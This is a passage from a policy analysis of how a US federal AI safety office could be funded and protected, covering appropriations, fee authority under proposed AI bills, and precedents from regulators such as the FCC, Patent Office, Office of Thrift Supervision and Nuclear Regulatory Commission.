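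The Act does much less to stop the department from spending the center's money elsewhere in NIST. It protects money that a law provides, and the center's share appears only in report language. If NIST spent that share on its other laboratories, it would still have spent the whole appropriation, so GAO would probably have no impoundment to object to.

The main obstacle is that reprogramming funds requires the appropriations committees' approval. These committees are also notified of structural changes. According to NIST's fiscal 2027 budget submission, they received notice of a reorganization on 8 April 2026. A committee's refusal probably does not legally bind an agency, because the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in 1983, but agencies mostly respect such refusals.

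### Money the executive can add

The executive branch has also used its discretion to give the center more to spend. Transformer reports a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, split into $5 million a year for two years. The loan raised the center's annual resources by about half without a vote in Congress on the center itself.

Congress set up the fund in 2017 to help agencies replace old computer systems and improve their security. A board selects the projects, and agencies normally repay the money within five years under a written agreement, though the board has sometimes accepted partial repayment. Transformer gives neither the purpose of the center's loan nor its repayment terms. The fund's purpose suggests the loan is more likely for computing or secure testing systems than for salaries. If the center had to repay the full loan over five years, it would owe $2 million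 a year, or a fifth of a $10 million appropriation. The loan would then be mostly an advance on money Congress has not yet granted, and it would be hard to repay unless the center's budget grew.

NIST can also favor the center within its own budget. The 2026 act cut the agency's research program by $13.25 million. According to the March briefing, NIST would protect its work on critical and emerging technologies, among other priorities, and spread the cut over everything else.

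### The Super Intelligence Force

A president can create a new body as well as fund an existing one. On 4 October 2026, five days after six technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs it. The vice chairs are Federal Trade Commission head Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon research chief Emil Michael, and federal personnel office head Scott Kupor. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, which houses the center.

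Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also belong to the Force, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The Hindustan Times also lists Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as a member, and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, as outside participants. The Force has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff on AI's risks, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027.

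Published accounts of the Force mention no budget, and it presumably works with staff on loan from its members' agencies. It has no legal power over developers. Its members keep the powers of their own posts, such as the power of Ferguson's commission to investigate companies, but they gain none by sitting on the Force. One question in its reported charter is whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, as the FRONTIER Act would.

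In a television interview on 12 October, Kupor said the government would not "sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for their own work. The Force was considering outside auditors who would report to company boards, with officials able to verify the results and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

On 3 December members of the Force met the accord's six signatories and agreed on a timetable. By 31 December each company is to have an internal safety team and an external auditor. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and each is to aim to have had its compliance reviewed by an independent board committee. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) describes the terms.

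The companies would have auditors about three months after signing the accord, while the FRONTIER Act would give the government 180 days just to write its main rules. But a company that missed the December date would break no law. The accord contemplates turning its commitments into law only "over time", as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) points out. Representative Trahan complains that the Force lacks a durable strategy backed by Congress.

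The center's history suggests that reversal is easy but not automatic. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, but the center survived because the Commerce Department found a use for it. The Force is more vulnerable because it has no known staff or laboratory of its own, and it may have little reason to continue once it delivers its report.

### Which tools a statute would remove

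Transformer argues that writing the center into law would help insulate it from political influence and keep a hostile administration from abolishing it. The second claim is stronger, because if a law required NIST to have the center and listed its duties, a Secretary could not lawfully abolish it, and no president could do so by revoking an order. But NSF and NASA have been established in law since the 1950s, and the administration still withheld their research money.

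| What the executive can do | Would a law creating the office stop it? | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish, rename or move the office | Largely, if the law fixes its name, place and duties | The same law |
| Release money slowly | No | A deadline for apportionment |
| Shrink the office's share in the spending plan, or reprogram it | No | A minimum sum for the office in the appropriations act itself |
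| Hold money until it expires | No | Money that does not expire |

Minimum sums and expiry dates are usually set in an appropriations act, so H.R. 9363 would not settle them by writing the center into law. A minimum sum seems the most valuable addition, because withholding the center's money would then be an impoundment that GAO could challenge. But if the center could not hire quickly enough to use that minimum well, NIST would still have to spend it there or ask Congress for permission to use it differently.

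The FRONTIER Act would constrain the executive even less on organization because it establishes no office. A Secretary could appoint an Under Secretary, assign a few staff and claim to have complied. A guaranteed budget also would not help much if the head of the office did not want it. In 2025, for example, the acting head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau declined to request money that the law made available to the bureau.

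## Legal authority to charge fees and to keep them

Fees from AI developers could make a federal office less dependent on annual appropriations, but only if the office has legal authority to charge them, keep the money in its own account, and spend it. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary charge developers a fee but would not let the office keep or spend the proceeds.

### Why an agency does not own the fees it collects

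Under the Miscellaneous Receipts Act, which dates from 1849, an official who receives money for the government must deposit it in the Treasury as soon as practicable, without deducting anything. The Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law. Under another statute, a law makes an appropriation only if it specifically states that it does, so officials cannot infer one from a law's general purpose. An agency that paid its staff out of fees without such an appropriation would enlarge its budget without Congress's consent.

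Congress often makes exceptions that let agencies keep their fees. One common kind is the *offsetting collection*, fee income that goes into the agency's own account, where the agency can spend it when a law says so. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) works this way. According to its fee notice, it must adopt a fee schedule each year that is expected to bring in as much as its annual appropriation for salaries and expenses. The appropriations act then credits the fees to the commission's account and reduces the taxpayers' share as the money arrives, normally to zero. Companies therefore pay for the agency, but Congress still decides how large it is. If Congress set the budget at $400 million and the fees brought in $410 million, the commission could spend only $400 million.

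Congress gave more freedom to the Office of Financial Research, a Treasury office that studies risks to the financial system. According to the office's *Treasury's Assessment Program*, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 directed the Treasury to charge large banks for the expenses of the office and a council of financial regulators, and for some costs of winding up failed firms. The money goes into a separate fund that the office can spend without an annual appropriation. The law also exempts the fund from apportionment by the White House budget office.

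Dodd-Frank also had the Federal Reserve cover the office's expenses for its first two years, while the Treasury worked out the fees. The Treasury needed most of that time. Its fee rule, *Assessment of Fees on Large Bank Holding Companies and Nonbank Financial Companies* (2012), appeared 22 months after the Act became law. An AI office that relied on fees alone could face a similar wait for its first funds.

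### What an agency can charge without a new law

An agency without its own fee authority can charge fees under a general statute that Congress passed in 1951, now section 9701 of title 31 of the U.S. Code. It lets the head of an agency issue regulations charging for "a service or thing of value". The charge must be fair and take into account the government's costs, the value to the recipient and the public interest served. The statute does not let the agency keep the proceeds.

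The Supreme Court read this power narrowly in *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974). The FCC had charged cable television systems an annual fee of 30 cents per subscriber to help recover the full cost of its regulation from the industries it oversaw. The Court distinguished a fee from a tax. People pay a fee when they ask for something, such as a license, that gives them a benefit the rest of society does not share. A tax can pay for benefits to the general public, and the Court did not want to assume that Congress had given an agency the power to tax. It therefore held that the FCC could not charge cable companies for the part of its work that benefited the public.

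On the same day, in *Federal Power Commission v. New England Power Company*, the Court rejected annual charges that spread a regulator's costs across the electricity and gas companies it oversaw. The 1951 statute allowed only specific charges for specific services to identifiable companies.

The Under Secretary could probably use this statute to charge private assessors for their licenses. An assessor applies voluntarily, and the license lets it sell a service that the largest developers must buy and gives it immunity from most lawsuits. An applicant could object that Congress, by writing one fee into the bill, meant to rule out others. The Under Secretary would have more trouble charging developers for the review of incident reports, because they do not ask for the review and much of the benefit goes to people their models might harm. The cost of writing regulations would be even harder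 to recover.

Congress can authorize much broader charges if it does so clearly. In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Company* (1989), the Court upheld fees that made pipeline operators pay for federal safety regulation, and it held that this would be constitutional even if the fees were taxes. Congress could therefore make AI developers pay for the entire office. The 1974 decisions matter only if Congress does not authorize the charge and the office tries to impose it anyway.

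The Government Accountability Office's *Federal User Fees: A Design Guide* (2008), which covers how to set, collect, use and review fees, bears on whether Congress should do this. It discusses the principle that identifiable users should pay for what benefits them and taxpayers for what benefits the public. On that principle, assessors would pay for licensing and taxpayers for much of the incident review. A supporter of broader fees could answer that developers should pay for the review because they create the risks that make it necessary. This seems a good reason, and Congress accepted similar reasoning for pipelines. The guide also explains that letting an agency use its fees freely gives the agency flexibility but leaves Congress fewer occasions to oversee it.

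Because the existing center belongs to NIST, it might also be able to charge developers for evaluations under one of two arrangements. NIST sells calibrations and reference materials and keeps the proceeds in a working capital fund, a standing account that customers' payments replenish. Federal technology-transfer law also lets a government laboratory accept and use money from a partner in a cooperative research agreement. But developers take part in evaluations voluntarily, and a large bill would give them a reason to stop.

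### The fee clause in the FRONTIER Act

The bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives has one fee clause, section 4(k)(4). It directs the Under Secretary to charge large frontier developers fees "sufficient to offset the expenses of administering this subsection". The uses of the fees therefore depend on what subsection (k) contains.

Subsection (k) creates a register of large developers. Each would file a statement listing its names, addresses, principal owners and three points of contact, and renew it at least once a year. The Under Secretary would publish a list of those that had filed. A developer that operated a frontier model without a current statement, or paid its fee late, would face a penalty of $10,000 a day. Running the register would amount to processing a short form from a small number of companies.

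The fee does not cover the expensive work, which is in other parts of the bill. Section 3 includes writing the rules for risk frameworks and assessors, and reviewing the size thresholds every two years. Section 5 includes licensing the assessors and ruling on disputed redactions. The Under Secretary's review of incident reports is in section 4, but the fee does not cover it because it falls under subsection (g).

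The word "sufficient" probably prevents the Under Secretary from setting a high registration fee to subsidize the other work. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court read the same word in a telephone-subsidy law as both a minimum and a maximum. If courts read the FRONTIER Act the same way, the fees must cover the cost of the register and may not exceed it.

If the register cost $0.5 million a year to run and the whole office cost $100 million, the fees would equal 0.5 percent of the office's budget. Ten large developers paying equal shares would each owe $50,000, the same as the penalty for five days' delay. Nobody has published an estimate of the register's cost, but even if it were $5 million, the fees would equal only 5 percent of the budget.

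The bill's nine sections contain no clause on where the fees go, whether the office may keep them or how it may spend them. Under the Miscellaneous Receipts Act, the fees would therefore go to the Treasury's general fund, not to the office. In the example, the government would recover its $0.5 million, but the office would still need the full $100 million from Congress.

The clause provides for fees to "offset the expenses" of the register but does not expressly allow the office to spend them. The drafters may have intended the fees to pay for the register, but the phrase is a weak basis for spending authority because of the rule against inferring appropriations. A fee can offset the government's overall expenses without adding anything to the account of the agency that collects it.

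The office would also need appropriated money to set up the register, even if the law let it keep the fees, because developers do not have to register or pay until a year after enactment, or later if they reach the size threshold after that. If the president signed the bill on 1 January 2027, the first fees would be due on 1 January 2028, six months after the deadline for the main regulations.

The bill's penalties would not fund the office either, because nothing in the bill would let it keep a share of them. A developer that stayed unregistered for a year could owe $3.65 million, about seven times the assumed annual cost of the register, but the Attorney General, or in some cases a state attorney general, would have to sue for it.

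Congress could fix the problem with one sentence crediting the fees to the office's account and letting the office spend them. The appropriations committees could also add it to the annual Commerce bill. The sponsors may have left the sentence out because House rules generally bar committees other than Appropriations from reporting a bill that appropriates money. The rules also reserve tax measures for the Ways and Means Committee, so a much broader charge on developers might have brought that committee into the negotiations. But the sponsors have given no public explanation, and their earlier draft included both kinds of provision.

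### The broader fees in the Great American AI Act draft

The June discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, from the same U.S. House sponsors, would grant all three powers. The center's director could charge licensed assessors and large developers to recover the center's costs. The money would go into a separate Treasury fund, from which the director could spend it "without further appropriation and without fiscal year limitation". Fees could not exceed the center's costs, and the director would have to set them by regulation after public comment.

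| | FRONTIER Act | Great American AI Act draft | FCC | Office of Financial Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Large developers | Large developers and assessors | Regulated communications companies | Large banks |
| Costs the fees can cover | The register | Nearly all the center's work | The whole salaries and expenses budget | The whole office and some related bodies |
| Can it keep the fees? | No | Yes | Yes, through the annual act | Yes |
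| Can it spend them without an annual appropriation? | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Under the draft, the same $100 million office could recover all its costs from fees, but the fees are optional, so the director could charge less or nothing. Different companies would also pay. The draft counts a developer as large if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it has no test of AI spending.

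The draft authorizes $100 million a year for the center and does not reduce that amount as the center collects fees. Read literally, the draft could allow the center to receive public money for a task, charge developers for the same task and keep both sums. Appropriators could prevent this by giving the center less. A clause like the FCC's would settle in advance how fees affect appropriations.

The draft also lets the director charge fees to recover the costs of running the incident-reporting system, but the director can spend those fees only on a separate list of functions. That list includes licensing assessors and reading their reports, but does not clearly include reviewing incidents. The director could therefore charge developers for incident review and still need appropriated money to carry it out.

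Some of the fees would be hard to justify to the companies. The center's 27 tasks include drawing up a list of occupations for AI training, which has little to do with the risks of any developer's model. The draft requires fees to be "reasonable", and a developer could cite that word to challenge a fee for such work.

The draft would also leave the White House some control over the center's spending. OMB normally apportions money that agencies can spend without an annual appropriation, and the draft has no exemption like the one for the Office of Financial Research. The fund would expire with the rest of the section after three years. If the director took office after five months and spent a year writing the fee rule, the center would have about 19 months to collect fees. The fee clause does not provide for any balance left at the end.

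### How the Patent Office lost fees it had collected

The Patent and Trademark Office's experience shows that an agency can collect its full costs in fees and still lack the money to operate. The office's budget comes from the same annual bill as the center's. In 1990 Congress added a 69 percent surcharge to patent fees so that inventors would pay for work that taxpayers had partly funded. The surcharge went into a special Treasury account, and the office could spend the money only when appropriators released it.

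From the early 1990s, appropriators often let the patent office spend less than it collected in fees. They set its spending limit below its expected fees, so they did not have to take money out of its account. The difference counted as savings in the appropriations bill, which left room for other programs under the bill's overall ceiling. Critics called this *fee diversion*, and the total by 2011 is commonly estimated at close to $1 billion. Patent applicants had little legal recourse. In *Figueroa v. United States* (2006), a federal appeals court rejected an inventor's claim that the practice was unconstitutional.

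In fiscal 2011, a full-year continuing resolution limited the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office to spending about $2.09 billion, although it collected roughly $209 million more in fees. Companies had paid to have their applications examined, but the office could not use all their money to hire examiners. Its director, David Kappos, stopped hiring and overtime in April and postponed a fast-track examination service and the opening of a Detroit branch office.

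The Senate's version of that year's patent reform would have let the office spend its fees without annual approval. Leaders of the House Appropriations and Budget Committees objected that this would weaken congressional oversight. The House replaced the provision with a reserve fund. Senator Tom Coburn tried to restore the Senate's version in September but lost by 50 votes to 48.

Under the America Invents Act, fees that the Patent Office collects above its annual spending limit go into a reserve fund that only the office can use. But the office still needs an appropriations act to take money out. In 2013, automatic budget cuts kept the office from spending about $148 million of its fees. The America Invents Act made it much harder to use patent fees for other programs, but it didn't guarantee that the office could spend them when it needed to.

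An AI office would face the same appropriations subcommittee as the Patent Office. A clause that let the office keep its fees but required Congress to release them each year would leave it exposed to the kind of delay the Patent Office suffered in 2011. That would still be much better than the FRONTIER Act's silence. A clause like the one in the June draft would avoid the delay, but the 2011 dispute suggests that appropriators would resist it.

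### How New York pays for its office

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the state's Department of Financial Services to divide the operating expenses of administering every obligation in the law, including indirect costs, among large developers "in pro rata shares". Unlike the FRONTIER Act's fee, these shares can therefore pay for incident review and rulemaking as well as the register.

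The federal clause may be a narrowed version of New York's. Both require a large developer to have a current statement and to pay before it may operate a frontier model. Both require it to list owners of 5 percent or more of a private company or 50 percent or more of a public one, and three levels of contact. The FRONTIER Act also repeats the phrase "in whole or in part", which New York's text follows with "in New York State" and which does little in a national law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final New York text on 27 March 2026, four months before the federal bill appeared, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. If the drafters started from New York's text, they narrowed the charge from the entire law to the register alone.

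New York's department began licensing cryptocurrency businesses in 2015 but did not propose charging them for supervision until late 2022. The Center Square's *Fees to be levied against New York licensed cryptocurrency businesses* reports that the department wanted the fees so it could hire enough staff to monitor compliance. The RAISE Act authorizes its AI office to recover costs from the start.

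The office, called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is still small. Its first full-time employee was Marc Gilman, whose appointment was reported on 21 September (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Department staff with expertise in AI and cybersecurity were already working on the law (WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*). The state has since opened its registration portal, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect (The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*).

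New York funded the law's administration before collecting money from developers. The state budget includes $10.4 million for the law's computer systems and staff, according to Finance.ua, a Ukrainian financial news site. If that figure is right, New York has budgeted slightly more to administer this law than Congress gave the federal testing center for fiscal 2026. The site's report does not make clear whether taxpayers will bear the cost or the department will later recover it from developers.

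The RAISE Act also does not specify how to calculate each developer's share. If eight developers split $10.4 million equally, each would pay $1.3 million, while dividing it by revenue would put most of the bill on the largest. The choice matters more in New York than it would under the FRONTIER Act, where each company's fee would be small.

Under New York's arrangement, the legislature still controls spending. The state constitution also requires an appropriation before money leaves the treasury, and the RAISE Act has no equivalent of the June draft's independent fund. It is unclear whether the assessments will pay for testing models. The Paypers reports that a separate center at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks.

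The FRONTIER Act as introduced could undermine this arrangement because it would limit state laws on transparency and incident reporting. New York can charge developers only for administering the obligations in its own law, so it could recover less if federal law displaced most of them. The sponsors' planned exception for stronger state laws might prevent this. Without that exception, the bill could weaken New York's office, which developers must fund, and assign similar work to a federal office with no guaranteed funding.

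## Fee income when only a few companies pay

New York will divide its AI office's costs among a small group of developers. A federal office funded by fees would have to do the same, so its income would depend on how many companies paid and the size of each one's share. A regulator with thousands of small payers loses little income when one of them closes, but an office with five payers could lose more from one closure than from most budget cuts.

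Suppose Congress widened the FRONTIER Act's fee, which funds only the register of developers, to pay for a whole office costing $100 million a year.

### How many developers would pay

Only large frontier developers would pay, meaning those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. Nobody has published an official count. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI almost certainly qualify. Microsoft and Amazon easily pass the financial tests and train their own models, so their status depends on whether those models used enough computing to count as frontier models. Some Chinese developers may qualify too, but the government could struggle to collect from a company with few American assets. A reasonable estimate is five to ten payers, and budgeting for the lower end is safer.

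The number of companies that pay the fee could go up or down. More companies will cross the spending threshold if AI development keeps getting more expensive, but mergers would reduce the number. The Under Secretary can also raise the thresholds, which would release the smallest developers from the fee.

The 36-month spending window would keep some companies liable for the fee for longer. If a developer spent $250 million a month and then stopped, it would still have $1 billion of spending in the window 32 months later. It would still owe the fee as long as its revenues also stayed high enough, although an insolvent company might not pay. Under the one-year revenue test in the June draft of the Great American AI Act, a company whose sales collapsed could stop owing the fee much sooner.

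### What one departure costs

Suppose five developers pay 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent of the $100 million. If the largest payer leaves, the office is short $40 million. It can recover the money from the other four only by raising each of their bills by two-thirds. The company that paid $30 million would then owe $50 million, and the smallest payer's bill would go from $5 million to about $8.3 million.

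If a payer with a share *s* of the total leaves, the other bills must rise by *s*/(1 − *s*). The increase is about 5 percent if the smallest of the five leaves, and about 1 percent if one of a hundred equal payers does. Each departure also increases the remaining payers' shares, so the next departure raises bills by more. After the largest payer has gone, the second largest pays half the budget, and its departure would double the remaining bills.

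The sum of the squared shares, a common measure of concentration, is 0.285 here. That is about the same as for 3.5 companies paying equal fees, so the two smallest companies add little protection.

If the law sets a fee rate, such as a percentage of revenue, the office loses money when one company pays less. If the law instead sets a budget and divides it among the companies, the others make up the difference, which gives them a strong reason to ask Congress for a smaller office.

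### Three ways to divide the bill

The table divides the same $100 million in three ways. It assumes that the office plans 20 evaluations a year at $5 million each.

| Developer | Equal shares | Shares by revenue | Charges per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 million | $40 million | $20 million (4 evaluations) |
| B | $20 million | $30 million | $30 million (6) |
| C | $20 million | $15 million | $25 million (5) |
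| D | $20 million | $10 million | $15 million (3) |
| E | $20 million | $5 million | $10 million (2) |
| Total if a pause in releases halves the evaluations | $100 million | $100 million | $50 million |

Equal shares are simple and predictable, but they favor large companies and reward mergers, since two companies that combine pay one share instead of two. They could also ruin a young company, because a developer just above the revenue threshold takes in about $17 million a year, less than its $20 million share.

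Shares based on revenue are easier for such a company to afford. But a developer that keeps its best model for internal use would pay little for that model, even though internal use is one of the risks the bill covers. There would also be a dispute over which revenue to count. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so a charge on its total revenue would fall mostly on its ad income, while a charge on AI revenue would require someone to decide how much of a search engine's income comes from AI.

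Congress could instead base the fee on AI development spending, which the bill already defines. But the definition includes spending on security and evaluation, so a developer that did more safety work would pay a higher fee.

Charges per evaluation match each bill to the work done, but they give a developer a reason to argue that its new version is too minor to need testing, and the office a reason to test more than necessary. Their worst feature is that the office would lose income in a pause while its payroll stayed the same, perhaps just when it needed its testers to study the problem that caused the pause. Under the other two methods, a pause would not reduce the total, though a long one might change the shares based on revenue.

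### The immigration agency's shortfall in 2020

Having many payers does little to protect fee income if they all stop paying at once. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services charges people and employers for applications, which fell when the pandemic closed the agency's offices and restricted travel. Income in its main fee account dropped about 41 percent, from $354.9 million in March 2020 to $209.6 million in April, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021).

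Edlow (2020), a senior official at the agency, told a House subcommittee that it had initially forecast that by the end of the fiscal year, applications and petitions would fall 61 percent and it would lose more than $1.3 billion. In June the agency sent furlough notices to about 13,400 employees, nearly 70 percent of the workforce according to CBS News' *Standoff over emergency funding leaves 13,400 immigration workers facing furlough*.

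Income was back to the previous year's level that same month. The agency canceled the furloughs in August, and its revenue for the year came within 1.7 percent of the original forecast. A critic's testimony, *Supplemental Statement for the Record* (2020), complained that the agency kept asking Congress for $1.2 billion after its receipts improved.

The pandemic was only part of the problem. In November 2019 the agency had already projected an annual shortfall of $1.2 billion unless it raised its fees (Emma 2020). The agency replied that the projection described a different scenario and that it had spent less than the projection assumed, but the earlier warning still makes it hard to attribute the 2020 crisis to bad luck alone.

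The agency may have been in danger even though its income recovered. GAO attributes the cancellation partly to savings from freezing hiring and committing about $500 million less to contracts than in the previous year. The agency could cut contracts this much because payroll made up only half of its budget. An AI office could also cut contracts, but if those contracts paid for computing, its testers would keep their jobs but have less computing power for tests.

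The agency's fees also pay for work that brings in no fee, including asylum cases. An AI office that relied on charges per evaluation would have the same problem if it reviewed incident reports from the public, because the reports would keep arriving after the income from evaluations stopped.

### Washington Mutual and the Office of Thrift Supervision

A dominant payer can do harm without leaving. The Office of Thrift Supervision regulated savings banks, known as thrifts, and was funded by their fees. It oversaw about 765 of them in 2009, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. From 2003 to 2008, one thrift, Washington Mutual, supplied 12 to 15 percent of the office's revenue, at least $30 million a year. That was roughly a hundred times what it would have paid if all thrifts had paid equally. In the five-company AI example,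 a company paying that percentage would be only the third-largest payer.

The office found more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008, according to The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision*. Year after year, it told the bank to fix its lending and then accepted promises to do so. The office took its first formal enforcement action against the bank on 7 September 2008, according to *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010). Regulators closed the bank 18 days later.

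In a 2007 email, the office's director, John Reich, called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent". The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee adds that Reich took an apologetic tone when he told the chief executive about an enforcement decision.

Levin said only that the fees "may be" part of the explanation for the office's leniency, which is not enough to conclude that they caused it. He also pointed to a belief inside the office that a profitable bank could go on taking risks. One examiner wrote that it was hard to justify doing more than "constantly nagging" a bank that had not yet suffered real losses.

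Treasury OIG (2010), the Treasury's inspector general, found that the thrift office and the regulator of national banks had repeatedly spotted warning signs at banks that later failed, and had acted too late. Most of those banks paid far less than Washington Mutual, so one bank's share of the fees cannot explain the whole pattern. (This does not clear fee funding in general, since both regulators lived on fees.)

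The office's fees depended on a thrift's size, condition and complexity, and weaker thrifts paid more. A lower rating for Washington Mutual would therefore have brought in more money at first. But the office risked losing income if the bank shrank or left. The bank had calculated that complying with new guidance on risky mortgages would reduce its lending by a third, and a thrift could change its charter and move to another regulator.

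AI developers could not choose another federal regulator under the FRONTIER Act, but a fee set as a percentage of revenue would still give the office a financial reason to avoid acting against its largest payer. If the Under Secretary advised the Secretary to suspend that company's main model, the office could lose much of its budget. A fixed budget divided among the companies would weaken this incentive, because the other developers would make up the lost fees.

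### Reactor closures and the nuclear regulator's fees

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lost fee-paying companies gradually. Since 1990, Congress has required it to recover most or nearly all of its budget from the companies it licenses. The commission charges by the hour for work on a particular application or plant and divides most other reactor costs equally among operating reactors through an annual fee.

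The United States had 104 operating reactors in 2012 and 92 in 2022. If the total they shared had stayed the same, each remaining reactor's fee would have risen by 13 percent over the decade. In the AI example, one company's departure immediately raises the others' bills by five times that percentage.

Even the slower decline led Congress to change the rules. In December 2018 it passed the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, which limits a reactor's annual fee, as far as practicable, to its 2015 level of about $4.8 million, adjusted for inflation. The act also excludes some costs from the fees, including work on rules for advanced reactors. The commission can waive the limit for a year if it tells Congress that the limit may compromise safety.

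The ADVANCE Act of 2024 lowered the hourly rate that companies developing advanced reactors pay the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The reduced rate leaves out much of the commission's overhead, and taxpayers cover the difference. Congress could similarly reduce evaluation charges for small AI developers without passing the cost to their larger rivals.

The limit on annual fees protects the companies more than the regulator. Once fees reach the limit, another closure leaves the commission with less money unless Congress adds some or the commission waives the limit. If Congress capped AI developers' fees at their starting level and the largest payer left, a $100 million office budget would fall to $60 million.

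### The EU's dispute with Meta and TikTok

Companies with large bills also have good reason to sue. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission charges the largest online platforms and search engines for the cost of supervising them. It calculates each fee from a service's average monthly users, as SCL's *General Court annuls European Commission's decisions setting supervisory fees* (2025) explains. No company pays more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide annual net income.

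On 10 September 2025 the General Court annulled TikTok's and Meta's fees for 2023 on procedural grounds, in *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) and a parallel judgment. The Commission had set its method for counting users in an implementing act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *General Court issued ruling annulling European Commission's decision setting TikTok's supervisory fee* (2025). It should have used a delegated act, a kind of rule that the European Parliament and the member states can block.

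The EU court kept the annulled fee decisions in effect for up to 12 months while the Commission corrected its rules, and the companies got no refunds for 2023, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU court annuls decision on DSA fees* (2025). Tar and Newman (2025) point out in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* that the court did not decide whether the Commission could fairly use outside data to count users. A corrected fee could therefore lead to another lawsuit.

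American courts can also leave a faulty rule in force while an agency repairs it, but they do not have to. In September 2020 a federal court blocked the immigration agency's new fees days before they were due to take effect, which made it harder for the agency to rebuild its savings. If a court canceled an AI office's fee rule and ordered refunds, the largest payer alone could be owed $40 million that the office had already spent.

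Catenaa's *Meta, TikTok win EU court fight over tech fees* (2025) reports that the two companies also argued that the EU method burdens profitable companies and exempts those that lose money. This objection would be more serious for AI, where a company can spend billions on training without making a profit. Under the EU's limit, a developer would need $80 billion in annual net income before it could owe $40 million. If the two largest payers in the example lost money and paid nothing, the other three would have to pay more than three times as much to fund the office.

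### Reserves and other protections

A reserve fund protects an office from a sudden loss of income, but only for a limited time. The AI office would need $40 million to replace its largest payer's fees for one year if that company left. Adding 10 percent to every bill would raise that much in four years. Congress would have to change both the June draft's three-year expiry and its cap on fees to make such a reserve possible.

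GAO favors reserves for agencies that depend on fees, but it wants them to justify the amount. The National Park Service tells many parks to carry over no more than 35 percent of the previous year's entrance and recreation fees, but its officials knew of no analysis behind that figure. In fiscal 2019, 53 of 153 parks exceeded the limit, and all 53 received waivers. Under the same limit, the AI office's maximum reserve would be $5 million less than the largest payer's annual bill.

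Minimum fees prevent income from disappearing when developers pause releases or make no profit. If each of the five developers owed at least $5 million a year, the office could count on $25 million a year even if it tested no models. A minimum does not help if a developer closes, and it would need an exception or a lower rate for companies with little revenue.

Multi-year averaging would stop one unusual year from sharply changing a company's share. If a developer's revenue was $40 billion for two years and then fell to $10 billion, a three-year average would base its fee on $30 billion. But averaging undercharges companies that are growing fast. A developer with revenues of $1 billion, $5 billion and then $25 billion would pay a fee based on about $10 billion, and its slower-growing rivals would pay more. Averaging also would not replace the fees lost when a company drops out.

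An appropriated base, a fixed sum that Congress provides each year, would keep the office open if it lost fees. If Congress provided $60 million and the five developers shared the other $40 million in the same proportions, losing the largest payer would cost the office $16 million instead of $40 million. The office would also have less to lose by offending that company. But stopgap laws and White House delays could still disrupt the base, so it should not be the office's only protection.

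The Federal Aviation Administration needed both savings and an appropriation in 2020. Taxes on air travel supply most of its money, and in March Congress suspended many of them until the end of the year. The agency drew on its existing balance until October, when Congress added $14 billion. Its officials told GAO that a response through the regular appropriations process would have taken at least half a year.

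An appropriated base combined with a reserve seems to be an AI office's best protection against losing a large payer. With the $60 million base, a $16 million reserve would cover the largest payer's share for a year, and a 10 percent surcharge on the $40 million in fees would fill it in four years. Neither the base nor the reserve would prevent a dispute like the one in the EU. To reduce that risk, Congress would have to write the fee formula into the law or state clearly who may set it and by what procedure.

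## Fee funding and independence from Congress and industry

A reserve and a well-written formula would steady an AI office's income, but they would not settle whether fees make the office more independent. Supporters of fee funding argue in three steps:

1. Appropriators can starve an agency, through hostility or neglect.
2. Fee income grows with an agency's workload, whatever the appropriators think of it.
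3. So fees protect an agency.

Opponents reach a very different conclusion:

1. An agency has to keep the goodwill of whoever pays it.
2. Firms that pay for their own examination want it to be quick and lenient.
3. So an agency that lives on those firms' money comes to serve them.

Each argument needs a further premise. Fees protect an agency only if the appropriators cannot reach the fee income and nobody else can cut it off. And payment gives a firm influence only if the firm can stop paying, or can bargain over what it gets for its money. (Nobody expects tax inspectors to go easy on the public because the public pays their salaries.)

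The testing center's budget was $10 million for three years, which supports the first step of the case for fees. The best evidence for the other steps comes from older regulators that get some or all of their money from outside the Treasury's general fund.

### What drug companies get for their fees

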